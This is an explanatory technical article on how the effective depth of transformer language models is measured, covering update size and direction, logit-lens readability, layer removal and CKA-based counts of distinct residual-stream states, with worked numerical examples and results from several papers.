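# Effective depth in transformer language models: how it is measured and why the estimates differ

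## What an estimate of effective depth measures

Effective depth is an estimate of how many of a language model's layers a prediction needs. Most language models are transformers, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and run the same stack of layers from bottom to top for every token. In Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter model has 28 layers and the 32-billion-parameter model has 64. Each layer uses memory and computing time, so there is a practical reason to ask whether all of them are necessary. Unnecessary layers could be removed, or the computation could stop before reaching them. The question is also of scientific interest. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) investigated whether deeper models build longer chains of computation or spread the same kind of computation over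 more layers.

The value of a model's effective depth depends on the method used to measure it. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied three rules to Qwen2.5-32B on one test of everyday language understanding and got effective depths of 69, 95 and 97 per cent of the layers. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, used a different definition and got values between 1.15 and 2.30 for models with 7 billion parameters or more, although those models have 32 to 64 layers. These results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Understanding how they differ requires knowing what a layer does.

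### One pass through the model

The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its embedding, a lookup table, turns each input token into a vector of 1,600 numbers, and the model adds information about the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position and to which every layer adds its output. Let $h_l$ be the stream after $l$ layers, so that $h_0$ is the starting value and, in a model with $L$ layers, $h_L$ is the stream after the last one.

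A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from the current position and earlier ones, and the feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, then processes each position separately. In the notation of Csordás and colleagues, with the two outputs written as $a_l$ and $m_l$:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

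The update is what the layer adds, $a_l + m_l$, which equals $h_{l+1} - h_l$.

Norm stands for a step that brings a vector to a standard size. The Qwen2.5 models use RMSNorm, which divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies the result by learned weights. The older layer normalisation also subtracts the mean. What matters for effective depth is where this step sits. In a pre-norm transformer, the default design in most large language models according to *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026), each sublayer normalises its own input and leaves the stream alone. The post-norm design, which *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes alongside it, normalises the sum after each addition. Without that rescaling, the final stream of a pre-norm model is a plain sum:

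$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the stream tends to grow with depth, and an update of a given length changes it proportionally less in later layers. A layer can also be left out, because the layers above it still receive everything that the layers below it have added.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_t$ into probabilities by $p(t) = e^{z_t} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

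The next token comes only from the distribution at the last position. The streams at earlier positions still matter, because attention at later positions takes information from them. A layer can therefore be important for the next token, for later tokens, or for both, so an experiment has to specify which effect it measures.

### Measuring the distance between two predictions

Many estimates compare the model's final distribution, $p$, with a distribution $q$ that a researcher has extracted from an intermediate layer or from a damaged copy of the model. The commonest measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

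$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, the final distribution $p$ is (0.9, 0.1) and the intermediate distribution $q$ is (0.5, 0.5). Using natural logarithms, which give the result in nats, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.37. $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is 0.51, so a threshold on KL is hard to interpret without knowing the order of the two distributions. KL also has no upper limit. If $q$ is (0.001, 0.999), $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ rises to 5.9. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) plots the divergence between GPT-2's final distribution and those of its earlier layers, and cuts the colour scale off at 30 because the values at the input are far higher.

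The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which credits the measure to Lin (1991), writes it as

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the average is (0.7, 0.3), and the two halves of the formula are 0.058 and 0.044. They add up to a divergence of 0.10 nats, whichever distribution comes first. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) notes that the divergence never exceeds log 2, which is 0.69 nats or 1 bit. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, chose this measure because it is symmetric and bounded, and treated a prediction as close to the final one when the divergence was 0.5 or less. Such a threshold needs a unit,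 because 0.5 is half of the maximum in bits but 72 per cent of it in nats.

Top-k overlap, a cruder measure, is the share of the k most probable tokens that two distributions have in common. If the final probabilities of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an intermediate distribution of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 has a top-2 overlap of one half, because only Sydney is in both top twos. An intermediate distribution of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has complete overlap, even though its most probable token is Sydney instead of Canberra. Csordás et al. and Hu et al. both use the top five tokens.

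### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than large language models. By 2016 the image classifiers known as residual networks had more than a hundred layers, arranged in blocks that add their output to a running sum much as transformer layers do. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, expanded that sum into separate paths. A signal can go through each block or bypass it, so a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths, most of them about n/2 blocks long. In a trained network of 110 layers and 54 blocks, they found that deleting one block made no noticeable difference to the error, except at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer of VGG, an older design without bypasses, reduced its accuracy to chance. They also measured the gradient, the signal that adjusts a network's weights in training,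 and found that almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks. A network trained only on these short paths had an error rate of 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 for the full network. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, added that the collection of paths becomes deeper as training proceeds. In work on image networks, "effective depth" can still mean average path length. By the definition in *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026), a block with two layers and a bypass has an effective depth of (2 + 0)/2 = 1, which can be calculated from the wiring diagram alone.

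Researchers measured effective depth in language models before it had that name. In 2020 nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer, and found that it often gave a good prediction of the next token long before GPT-2's last layer. *B2T Connection* (2022) compared layer outputs in small translation models and concluded that the higher layers of pre-norm transformers do less than those of post-norm ones. Csordás and colleagues then combined several such measurements on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Their paper is about using depth "efficiently", and the phrase "effective depth" comes from the name of its code repository. Hu and colleagues credited them with the concept and quantified it.

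### Four questions under one name

One way to estimate effective depth is to find where the layers' updates to the residual stream become small or change character. Csordás and colleagues divide the length of each update by the length of the stream it joins, a ratio known as the relative contribution. Hu and colleagues look at direction instead, and mark the layer at which updates stop partly cancelling what is already in the stream and begin to reinforce it. Both methods measure how the layers change the stream, but they don't show whether the output depends on those changes.

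A second group of estimates is based on the layer at which the final prediction becomes readable. Researchers use a lens, which turns the stream at an intermediate layer into a distribution over the next token, and look for the layer where that distribution comes close to the final one. The estimate depends on the lens as well as the model, because the stream can contain information that a given lens cannot decode.

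Engineers more often want to know which layers they can remove without harm. In its section on layer utilization and effective depth, *SiameseNorm* (2026) removes single layers from trained models and records how much the prediction error rises on web text. *Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* builds on the observation that many layers can be reordered or removed with little loss of accuracy. Its method runs neighbouring layers in parallel, which made Llama 2 7B 1.19 times as fast and lowered its average benchmark accuracy by 1.5 per cent. The estimate depends on what counts as harm and how many layers are removed at once.

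Gahtan and colleagues estimate how many distinct states the stream passes through. They compare the stream at every pair of depths and condense the similarities into one number, which is 1 if all the states are alike and $L$ if they are unrelated. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, this number is roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the layer count. Pruning studies, which remove layers to reduce the compute a model needs, report that 25 to 50 per cent of layers can go. Gahtan and colleagues warn against treating their number as a count of necessary layers, because it describes how varied the states are, whereas pruning tests how much damage a task can tolerate. Such a count would imply that at least 95 per cent of layers could be removed.

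An invented model shows how much the four answers can differ. It has ten layers and a vocabulary of two words, Sydney and Canberra, and it has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is". Its stream holds two numbers. The first carries the context and favours neither city. The second favours Sydney when positive and Canberra when negative. The embedding is (2, 0). Layers 1 to 4 each add (2, 0.05), which brings the stream to (10, 0.2), and layers 5 to 9 add nothing. Layer 10 adds (0, −0.4), but only if the first number has reached 10, so its correction depends on the first four layers. The final stream is (10, −0.2).

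To get a prediction, the model divides the stream by its root mean square, about 7.07, and multiplies the second number of the result by 50 for Sydney's logit and by −50 for Canberra's. After layer 9, the logits are 1.41 and −1.41, which give Sydney a probability of 94 per cent. Layer 10 reverses the signs, so Canberra then has 94 per cent.

- **Size of updates.** The first four updates are 100, 50, 33 and 25 per cent as long as the stream they join, and the update of layer 10 is 4 per cent as long. If an update has to exceed 10 per cent to count, the effective depth is 4.
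- **Readability.** Sydney leads after every layer from 1 to 9, and Canberra appears on top only after layer 10. The effective depth is 10.
- **Removal.** Layers 5 to 9 can all go and the answer stays the same. Without any one of the other five layers the model answers Sydney, so it needs 5.
- **Distinct states.** The context number dominates the stream throughout, and the cosine similarity between any two states is above 0.999 (1 means the same direction). By direction there is about 1 state.

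The readability figure also depends on the rule for deciding when a prediction is close to the final one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions after layers 9 and 10 is 0.48 nats, or 0.69 bits. A threshold of 0.5 nats would therefore accept the prediction after layer 9, even though it ranks the wrong city first, while a threshold of 0.5 bits would reject it.

Late corrections of this kind also occur in real models. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" was about to recur, and the correct word became the logit lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half make much smaller updates than those in the first, but skipping a layer in the second half changes the current token's prediction about as much as skipping one in the first.

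### How papers number the layers

Papers differ in how they number layers and how they convert a layer number to a fraction of the model's depth. Hu and colleagues start at 0, so the 24th layer of a 32-layer model is layer 23. They compute the effective depth ratio as (depth + 1)/L, where L is the number of layers, which gives 24/32 = 0.75. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, also starts at 0 but divides by L − 1, so the first layer has depth 0, the last has depth 1, and the 24th has depth 23/31 = 0.74. Chen and colleagues count from 1 to L, as do Gahtan and colleagues. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divides the layer number by L, which gives 0.75 for the 24th layer if the numbering starts at 1 and 0.72 if it starts at 0.

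Papers also number the states differently. Csordás and colleagues call the embedding $h_0$, so $h_{20}$ is the stream after 20 layers. Hu assigns index 0 to the output of the first layer, so the state with index 20 comes after 21 layers. The word "layer" can be ambiguous too. The residual network of Veit and colleagues has 110 layers but only 54 blocks, and a transformer has twice as many sublayers as layers.

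An error of one layer is only 1.6 percentage points in a 64-layer model, but it is 3.6 points in a 28-layer model, which is as large as some of the differences that researchers compare. On a set of school mathematics problems, the KL rule of Hu and colleagues puts the effective depth of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at layer 23 and that of a reasoning model derived from it at layer 24. The ratios are 0.86 and 0.89, and misnumbering the layers of either model by one could erase the difference or double it.

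## Measuring what each layer adds

The simplest measurements of depth compare each layer's update with the residual stream it is added to, and they require only one forward pass through the model. Csordás and colleagues measure both the length and the direction of each update.

### Length and direction of an update

Relative contribution, the ratio of an update's length to the stream's, has one value for the whole layer and one for each sublayer:

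$$\text{layer: } \frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|} \qquad \text{attention: } \frac{\|a_l\|}{\|h_l\|} \qquad \text{MLP: } \frac{\|m_l\|}{\|h_l + a_l\|}$$

The bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The MLP has a different denominator because it works on the stream after attention has added its output.

The sublayer values need not add up to the value for the layer. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), attention adds (3, 0) and the MLP adds (−3, 1). The relative contribution is 0.30 for attention and 0.24 for the MLP, but the layer as a whole adds only (0, 1), a relative contribution of 0.10. A low value for a whole layer can mean that its two sublayers did little, or that they largely cancelled each other.

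The direction of an update $u$ relative to the stream $h$ is given by their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$\cos(u, h) = \frac{u \cdot h}{\|u\| \, \|h\|}$$

Csordás et al. compute it for the same three pairs of vectors. They take a value near zero to suggest that the layer is writing a new feature (a piece of information the model represents as a direction). A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing features already in the stream, and a positive value suggests that it is strengthening them.

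Working out how far an update moves the stream requires both its relative contribution and its cosine with the stream. If the stream is (10, 0), the updates (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have a relative contribution of 0.5, with cosines of 0.6 and −0.6. The first produces (13, 4), which points 17 degrees away from the original direction. The second produces (7, 4), which is shorter and points 30 degrees away. An update that partly cancels the stream turns it further than an equally long one that reinforces it. This change in direction usually matters more than the change in length, because the model normalises the stream before each sublayer and before the output.

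### Measurements on Llama, Qwen and OLMo

For their main results, Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The stream lengthened rapidly with depth, while the sublayer outputs lengthened more slowly. Relative contribution stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model and then dropped sharply near the middle, most of all in attention. Contributions rose again in the last few layers.

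The cosine changed at the same place. It was near zero in the first layer, which the researchers think gathers context from neighbouring tokens, and mostly positive in the layers just after it. It was then largely negative until around the middle, where it switched abruptly to positive. The layers that make small updates therefore also tend to reinforce what the stream already contains. Hu and colleagues later used this change of sign to estimate effective depth.

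The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 have a similar drop. In the Qwen 3 models, the later layers' contributions drop less than in Llama, especially in the 14B model. The 32B model uses all its layers, and its early layers contribute less than its late ones. But the cosines follow a similar pattern in every model tested, so the two measures conflict on whether the second half of Qwen 3 32B is less active.

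A later version of the paper adds OLMo 2, a family of openly documented models, and Csordás and colleagues describe the second half of the layers as weaker in all three families. That description is too broad to cover Qwen 3 32B. The ten problems are also all mathematical, so the measurements give little evidence of how the profile might vary with the kind of text.

### How much decline to expect without learning

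Some decline in relative contribution would occur even if the layers had learned nothing. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, work out an idealised case in which the embedding has length 1 and each layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to the stream. By Pythagoras' theorem, each addition raises the squared length by 1. If the first layer is number 1, the stream after $l$ layers has length

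$$\|h_l\| = \sqrt{1 + l}$$

The update of layer $l$ joins the stream that left the layer before, which has length $\sqrt{l}$, so its relative contribution is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}$$

This gives 0.22 at layer 20 and 0.13 at layer 60. The updates need not be exactly perpendicular, because independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the same growth rate from random updates and concludes that, to overwrite what $L$ earlier layers have written, a layer has to produce an output about $\sqrt{L}$ times the usual length, or eight times after 64 layers.

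In an 80-layer network that follows the baseline exactly, the average relative contribution is 0.28 in the first half and 0.13 in the second, so addition alone would make the second half contribute less than half as much as the first. But the baseline declines smoothly, from 0.17 to 0.15 between layers 35 and 45, without the sharp drop seen in Llama 3.1 70B. It also doesn't rise again at the end, and its cosine is zero throughout. The evidence that training has divided Llama into two phases is therefore the steady first half, the sudden drop and the cosine's change of sign, rather than the low values of the later layers.

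With a fixed cut-off, it is easy to mistake the baseline for a finding. If a layer has to contribute at least 0.15 to count, the idealised network has an effective depth of 44, whether it has 60 layers or 200. An estimate based on relative contribution should at least be compared with the baseline of $1/\sqrt{l}$.

The baseline assumes that updates are perpendicular to the stream. If all updates pointed the same way as the embedding, the stream would grow in proportion to depth and the relative contribution would be $1/l$, or 0.05 at layer 20 and 0.017 at layer 60. Figliolia and Millidge expect something close to this early in training, when the layers' outputs resemble the embedding. Only updates that consistently point against the stream can stop it from growing. The baseline also needs adjusting for sublayers, because each layer adds to the stream twice. If every sublayer output has length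 1, attention contributes 0.16 at layer 20 and 0.09 at layer 60.

### Why training doesn't remove the decline

Later layers could in principle maintain their relative contribution by producing longer updates. If every layer of the idealised network from the 20th onwards held its relative contribution at 0.22, the stream would lengthen by about 2.5 per cent per layer. Layer 60's update would then have to be 2.65 times as long as layer 20's.

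Two features of ordinary training make it harder for later layers to produce outputs that keep pace with the growing residual stream. First, each sublayer in a pre-norm model receives an input of standard size, so at the start of training all sublayers produce outputs of the same expected length. A later layer needs larger weights to produce longer outputs. Second, most training uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this discourages later layers from compensating for the stream's growth. Trained models still produce some large outputs, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* identifies the learned scaling factors in normalisation as their likely source.

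Figliolia and Millidge also note that the length of the residual stream vector varies from token to token, but normalisation removes this information before the sublayer receives its input. The sublayer can therefore adapt its output to the average length at its depth, but not to the length for a particular token. If two tokens' vectors have the same direction but different lengths, they get much the same update, which changes the direction of the shorter vector more.

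In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) use "curse of depth" to describe their observation that nearly half the layers of modern language models are less effective than expected. They explain this mainly by the position of the normalisation step. They analyse the variance of the stream's entries, which is proportional to the stream's squared length when the entries average zero. Assuming that the stream and the weights are independent and normally distributed, they find that the variance grows at least linearly with the number of layers and at most exponentially. The lower limit is the growth rate of the $1/\sqrt{l}$ baseline.

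Their argument then turns to derivatives, which describe how a small change in a layer's input affects its output. For a pre-norm sublayer $f$, the derivative is

$$I + \frac{\partial f(\mathrm{Norm}(h))}{\partial \mathrm{Norm}(h)} \, \frac{\partial \mathrm{Norm}(h)}{\partial h}$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the bypass and the rest from the sublayer. As the stream vector gets longer, the last factor shrinks and the expression approaches $I$, so the layer passes on a small change in its input almost unchanged. If the variance grows exponentially, the combined effect of all the layers on such a change stays below a fixed limit however many layers the model has, so the deepest ones can add very little to it. Sun and colleagues plotted these derivatives for Llama 2 7B and found them closer to the identity in deeper layers.

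A derivative close to the identity partly reflects the stream's length, so it is weaker evidence of an idle layer than it may seem. A change of length 1 can turn a stream of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but a stream of length 100 by only about 0.6 degrees. Normalisation keeps the stream's direction and discards its length, so the sublayer's response to the change is about ten times smaller in the second case. It may still respond just as strongly to a 6-degree turn in the longer stream.

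Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the position of normalisation matters. They trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in this respect. In the pre-norm model, the states became more alike with depth, and removing most of the layers after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, the similar and expendable layers were the early ones. Returning to post-norm isn't an easy fix, however, because the post-norm models failed to train in the larger runs, from 250 million parameters upwards.

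The role of weight decay is less clear. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay went with lower variance and more effective layers. This seems to contradict the idea that weight decay weakens the later layers, but the two effects can coexist. If every update in the idealised network is reduced from 1 to 0.1 and the embedding stays at 1, the relative contribution falls from 0.22 to 0.092 at layer 20 and from 0.13 to 0.079 at layer 60. The decline between layers 20 and 60 is then 13 per cent instead of 42. Weight decay might thus make it harder for a late layer to write a long update, but also make a long update less necessary by slowing the growth of the stream.

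The same researchers trained models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical settings. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) rose by more than 10 per cent. By this measure, all 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, as were 18 of the 32 in the deepest. (Elsewhere the paper gives the effective shares as 0.75 and 0.53, so the exact counts are uncertain.) Although the share of effective layers fell, the deepest model had more of them than the shallowest and made better predictions.

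### Attempts to strengthen the later layers

The remedy of Sun and colleagues, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1}) \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}$$

Although the method is meant to strengthen the later layers, it makes their inputs smaller. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input and the updates are still perpendicular, the relative contribution in the idealised network falls from the baseline of 0.22 to 0.10 at layer 20, and from 0.13 to 0.05 at layer 60. The method therefore doesn't give the later layers larger relative updates at the start of training, so if it helps, it must be because of what the layers learn when the stream grows more slowly.

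Scaling helped in the original experiments. In a 130-million-parameter model, the variance after the final layer reached about 175 with ordinary pre-norm but stayed near 25 with scaling. Scaling also lowered that model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.73 to 25.76. It lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model, and training loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in a 7-billion-parameter model. But dividing the residual stream itself after each addition made training diverge, and combining the method with initial weights already scaled for depth gave worse results than using it alone.

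Independent tests of LayerNorm Scaling have been less favourable. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, 2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion in Sun et al.'s 7-billion-parameter run. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss slightly in the smaller model, from 2.18 to 2.16, but not in the larger one, where the loss was 1.97 with it and 1.96 without. In the larger model it raised the score on synthetic reasoning tasks from 34.8 to 44.4 per cent but lowered the score on mathematical word problems from 13.8 to 11.0. Several measures also showed less use of the later layers than in the ordinary model. The influence on later tokens was concentrated in earlier layers, and the predictions read from intermediate layers came close to the final ones sooner. Lower variance evidently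 doesn't guarantee that a model uses its later layers more.

In the experiments of *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the learning rate chosen separately for each method and depth. Ordinary pre-norm at a shared learning rate kept improving up to 256 layers but was worse at 512, while the new method improved almost steadily up to 512. The 512-layer figures come from a single training run per method. The pre-norm result matters for interpreting small updates, because layer 256 had a relative contribution of only 6 per cent, yet making the network that deep still reduced the loss.

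A more direct approach is to set the relative contribution by design. Figliolia and Millidge separate the stream's length from its direction. Their method removes the part of each update that is parallel to the stream and rescales the rest to a standard length. It then multiplies the result by the stream's current length and by a strength that depends on the input and has a learned maximum. That strength is the relative contribution, and it no longer depends on the stream's length.

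They compared this design with ordinary models of 18 to 40 layers. All the models had about 900 million parameters, of which about 150 million were active for each token, so the deeper ones were narrower. The new design had a lower training loss at every depth, and its advantage grew with depth. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, it raised accuracy from 50.8 to 51.7 per cent at 18 layers and from 51.5 to 53.4 per cent at 40. In the new design, the total angle by which the layers turned the stream grew roughly in proportion to depth, whereas in the ordinary models it began to level off.

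One result from the study is evidence against treating every decline as a defect. The researchers tested several starting values for the maximum strength, including some that were more even across layers. The best was $1/\sqrt{l}$, which matches the decline in the idealised network. Training could then change these values.

Growing a model during training can also change the profile. Kapl and colleagues applied the relative-contribution and cosine measures to models that start shallow and gain depth by copying blocks of four layers into the middle. In the middle of the finished models, attention's relative contribution rose from the first layer of each block to the last, then started low again in the next block. With one of the two copying methods, the cosine also rose within each block, from about zero or slightly below to slightly above zero, while the ordinary model's cosine was fairly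 flat. Because the training procedure produces these cycles, an isolated dip in relative contribution may reflect a layer's role within a block rather than the start of an unused region.

### When a small update changes the answer

The effect of a small update on the prediction depends on the update's direction. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised residual stream with that token's row of the output matrix, so the gap between two logits depends on the stream's component along the difference between their rows.

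Take a model whose stream has 4,096 entries and whose final normalisation brings the stream to a length of 64, the square root of 4,096. Monday and Tuesday are the two leading candidates for the next token, and the difference between their output rows has length 1. Before the last layer, the stream has length 100, and its component along the Monday-minus-Tuesday direction is −2. The logit gap is

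$$64 \times \frac{-2}{100} = -1.28$$

Between the two words, Tuesday has a probability of 78 per cent.

The last layer now adds an update of length 5 along the Monday-minus-Tuesday direction. The update's cosine with the stream before the addition is −0.02. The component rises from −2 to 3, while the length of the stream barely changes, from 100 to 100.02. The new gap is 64 × 3/100.02, or 1.92, which gives Monday a probability of 87 per cent. An update only 5 per cent as long as the stream reversed the prediction, although it turned the stream by less than 3 degrees.

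An update of the same length at right angles to both the stream and the Monday-minus-Tuesday direction would leave the gap at −1.28, so it would not affect the choice between these words. Its relative contribution would also be 5 per cent and its cosine 0, so the two measurements would not distinguish it from the update that decided the answer.

The example also shows when a small update is likely to matter. In this model, an update of 5 per cent can overcome a gap of at most about 3.2 logits, which corresponds to a probability of 96 per cent for the leading word. A much smaller update can reverse the prediction when the top two words are close. A small update in the last layer can't reverse a very confident prediction, but one in an earlier layer might, because a later sublayer can respond strongly to a slight change in the stream's direction.

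A large update can also have almost no direct effect on the output. If a layer adds a vector half as long as the stream and in the same direction, its relative contribution is 0.5 and its cosine is 1. Final normalisation removes this change in length, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. The update still reduces the relative weight of later updates, because they are added to a stream that is one and a half times as long.

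Averaging is another source of error, because a layer might make small updates for most tokens and a large one for only a few. Csordás and colleagues report the mean relative contribution, but in their layer-skipping experiments they take the maximum effect over tokens and prompts, because some later layers might matter only rarely. Gahtan and colleagues make the related point that successive states of the accumulated stream can remain highly correlated even when the updates between them are meaningful.

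### What the cosine can hide

Csordás and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the labels "writing", "erasing" and "strengthening". The first is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more features than the stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A new feature may then have a positive or negative cosine with the stream simply because its direction overlaps with the directions of features already there. The second is that a layer may erase or strengthen some features and write others in the same update, in which case the cosine doesn't reveal the new ones.

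The second problem can be large even when the cosine seems to give a clear answer. In the earlier example, the update (−3, 4) had a cosine of −0.6 with the stream (10, 0), which suggests erasure, but its larger component, 4, was entirely new. The share of an update's squared length that lies along the stream is the square of the cosine. With a cosine of −0.2, 96 per cent of the squared length is therefore at right angles to the stream, and the cosine gives no information about that part of the update.

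A layer that erases a feature can also have a cosine near zero, as if it were writing a new one. If the stream is (10, 1) and a layer adds (0, −1), it removes the second feature, but the cosine is only −0.10 because the first feature dominates the stream. The change of sign in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B is good evidence that the updates change character there, but to find out which features they add or remove, a researcher would have to compare the updates with the directions of particular features rather than with the whole stream.

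## Counting distinct states in the residual stream

The relative contribution and the cosine compare one update with the residual stream it is added to. Gahtan and colleagues instead compare the accumulated stream at different depths, over thousands of texts. Their count of distinct states, $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$, is between 1 and 2 for most models, trained or untrained, so interpreting it depends mainly on knowing what value to expect.

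### Comparing the states of two layers

Two layers can hold the same information in different directions of the stream, so comparing their states entry by entry could be misleading. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares which texts have similar states at each layer. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* for comparing layers within and between networks.

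To compute it, a researcher runs $n$ texts through the model and stores one state per text for each layer. The states of layer $l$ form a matrix $H_l$ with one row per text. After subtracting each column's average, the similarity of layers $l$ and $m$ is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(l, m) = \frac{\|H_m^\top H_l\|_F^2}{\|H_l^\top H_l\|_F \, \|H_m^\top H_m\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when the two layers' states vary together across the texts, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

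Suppose there are four texts, in formal English, informal English, formal French and informal French. One layer records only the language, as (1, 1, −1, −1), and another records only the formality, as (1, −1, 1, −1). The products of corresponding entries sum to zero, so the CKA of the two layers is 0. A third layer that records both has a CKA of 16/(4 × 5.66), or 0.71, with each of the others. Rotating all of a layer's states together, or multiplying them by the same number, doesn't change CKA.

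### From pairs of layers to one number

Gahtan et al. first average the similarities of all pairs of layers that are $k$ layers apart:

$$\rho(k) = \frac{1}{L-k} \sum_{l=1}^{L-k} \mathrm{CKA}(l, l+k)$$

They then combine these averages:

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L}{1 + \frac{2}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} (L-k)\,\rho(k)}$$

The formula comes from statistics, where it estimates how many independent observations a correlated series is equivalent to. The weight $L - k$ is the number of pairs at distance $k$, so every pair counts equally. $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is therefore 1 divided by the average entry of the full $L \times L$ table of similarities.

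If the layers are unrelated, the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its average is $1/L$ and $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is $L$. If all the layers are alike, every entry is 1 and $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1.

### The value for an idealised stack

The states at different layers of a transformer must be related, because each state contains everything that earlier layers have added. To find out how much similarity this creates, Gahtan and colleagues consider a stack in which the updates of different layers are uncorrelated across texts and all have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the entries of an update vary together. They leave out the embedding.

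After $l$ layers the stream is a sum of $l$ such updates, so its covariance is $l\Sigma$. A later state, after $m$ layers, shares exactly those $l$ updates with it, so the covariance between the two states is also $l\Sigma$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}(l, m) = \frac{l^2 \|\Sigma\|_F^2}{l\|\Sigma\|_F \cdot m\|\Sigma\|_F} = \frac{l}{m}$$

The similarity of layers 8 and 32, for example, is 0.25. Layer $m$'s similarities to all earlier layers add up to $(1 + 2 + \dots + (m-1))/m$, or $(m-1)/2$. Summing over all layers, counting each pair twice and adding the diagonal gives a total of $L(L+1)/2$ for the table. The denominator of the formula for $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is this total divided by $L$, or $(L+1)/2$, and

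$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

The result is 1.5 with 3 layers, 1.94 with 32, and 1.998 with 1,000. It never reaches 2, even though every layer adds something unrelated to what the others add.

Gahtan and colleagues call this the reference for maximally diverse updates, but that description depends on assuming equal covariance. If each layer instead writes to its own separate set of directions, with the same amount of variation as every other layer, the updates are even less alike. Yet the similarity of layers $l$ and $m$ rises from $l/m$ to $\sqrt{l/m}$, and $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ for 32 layers falls to 1.46. A value below $2L/(L+1)$ therefore doesn't by itself prove that the layers repeat one another.

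### Results for sixteen models

The researchers ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through sixteen models and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each passage. Llama 3.1 8B has a $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ of 0.046. Multiplying by its 32 layers gives a $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of about 1.47, 24 per cent below the idealised value of 1.94.

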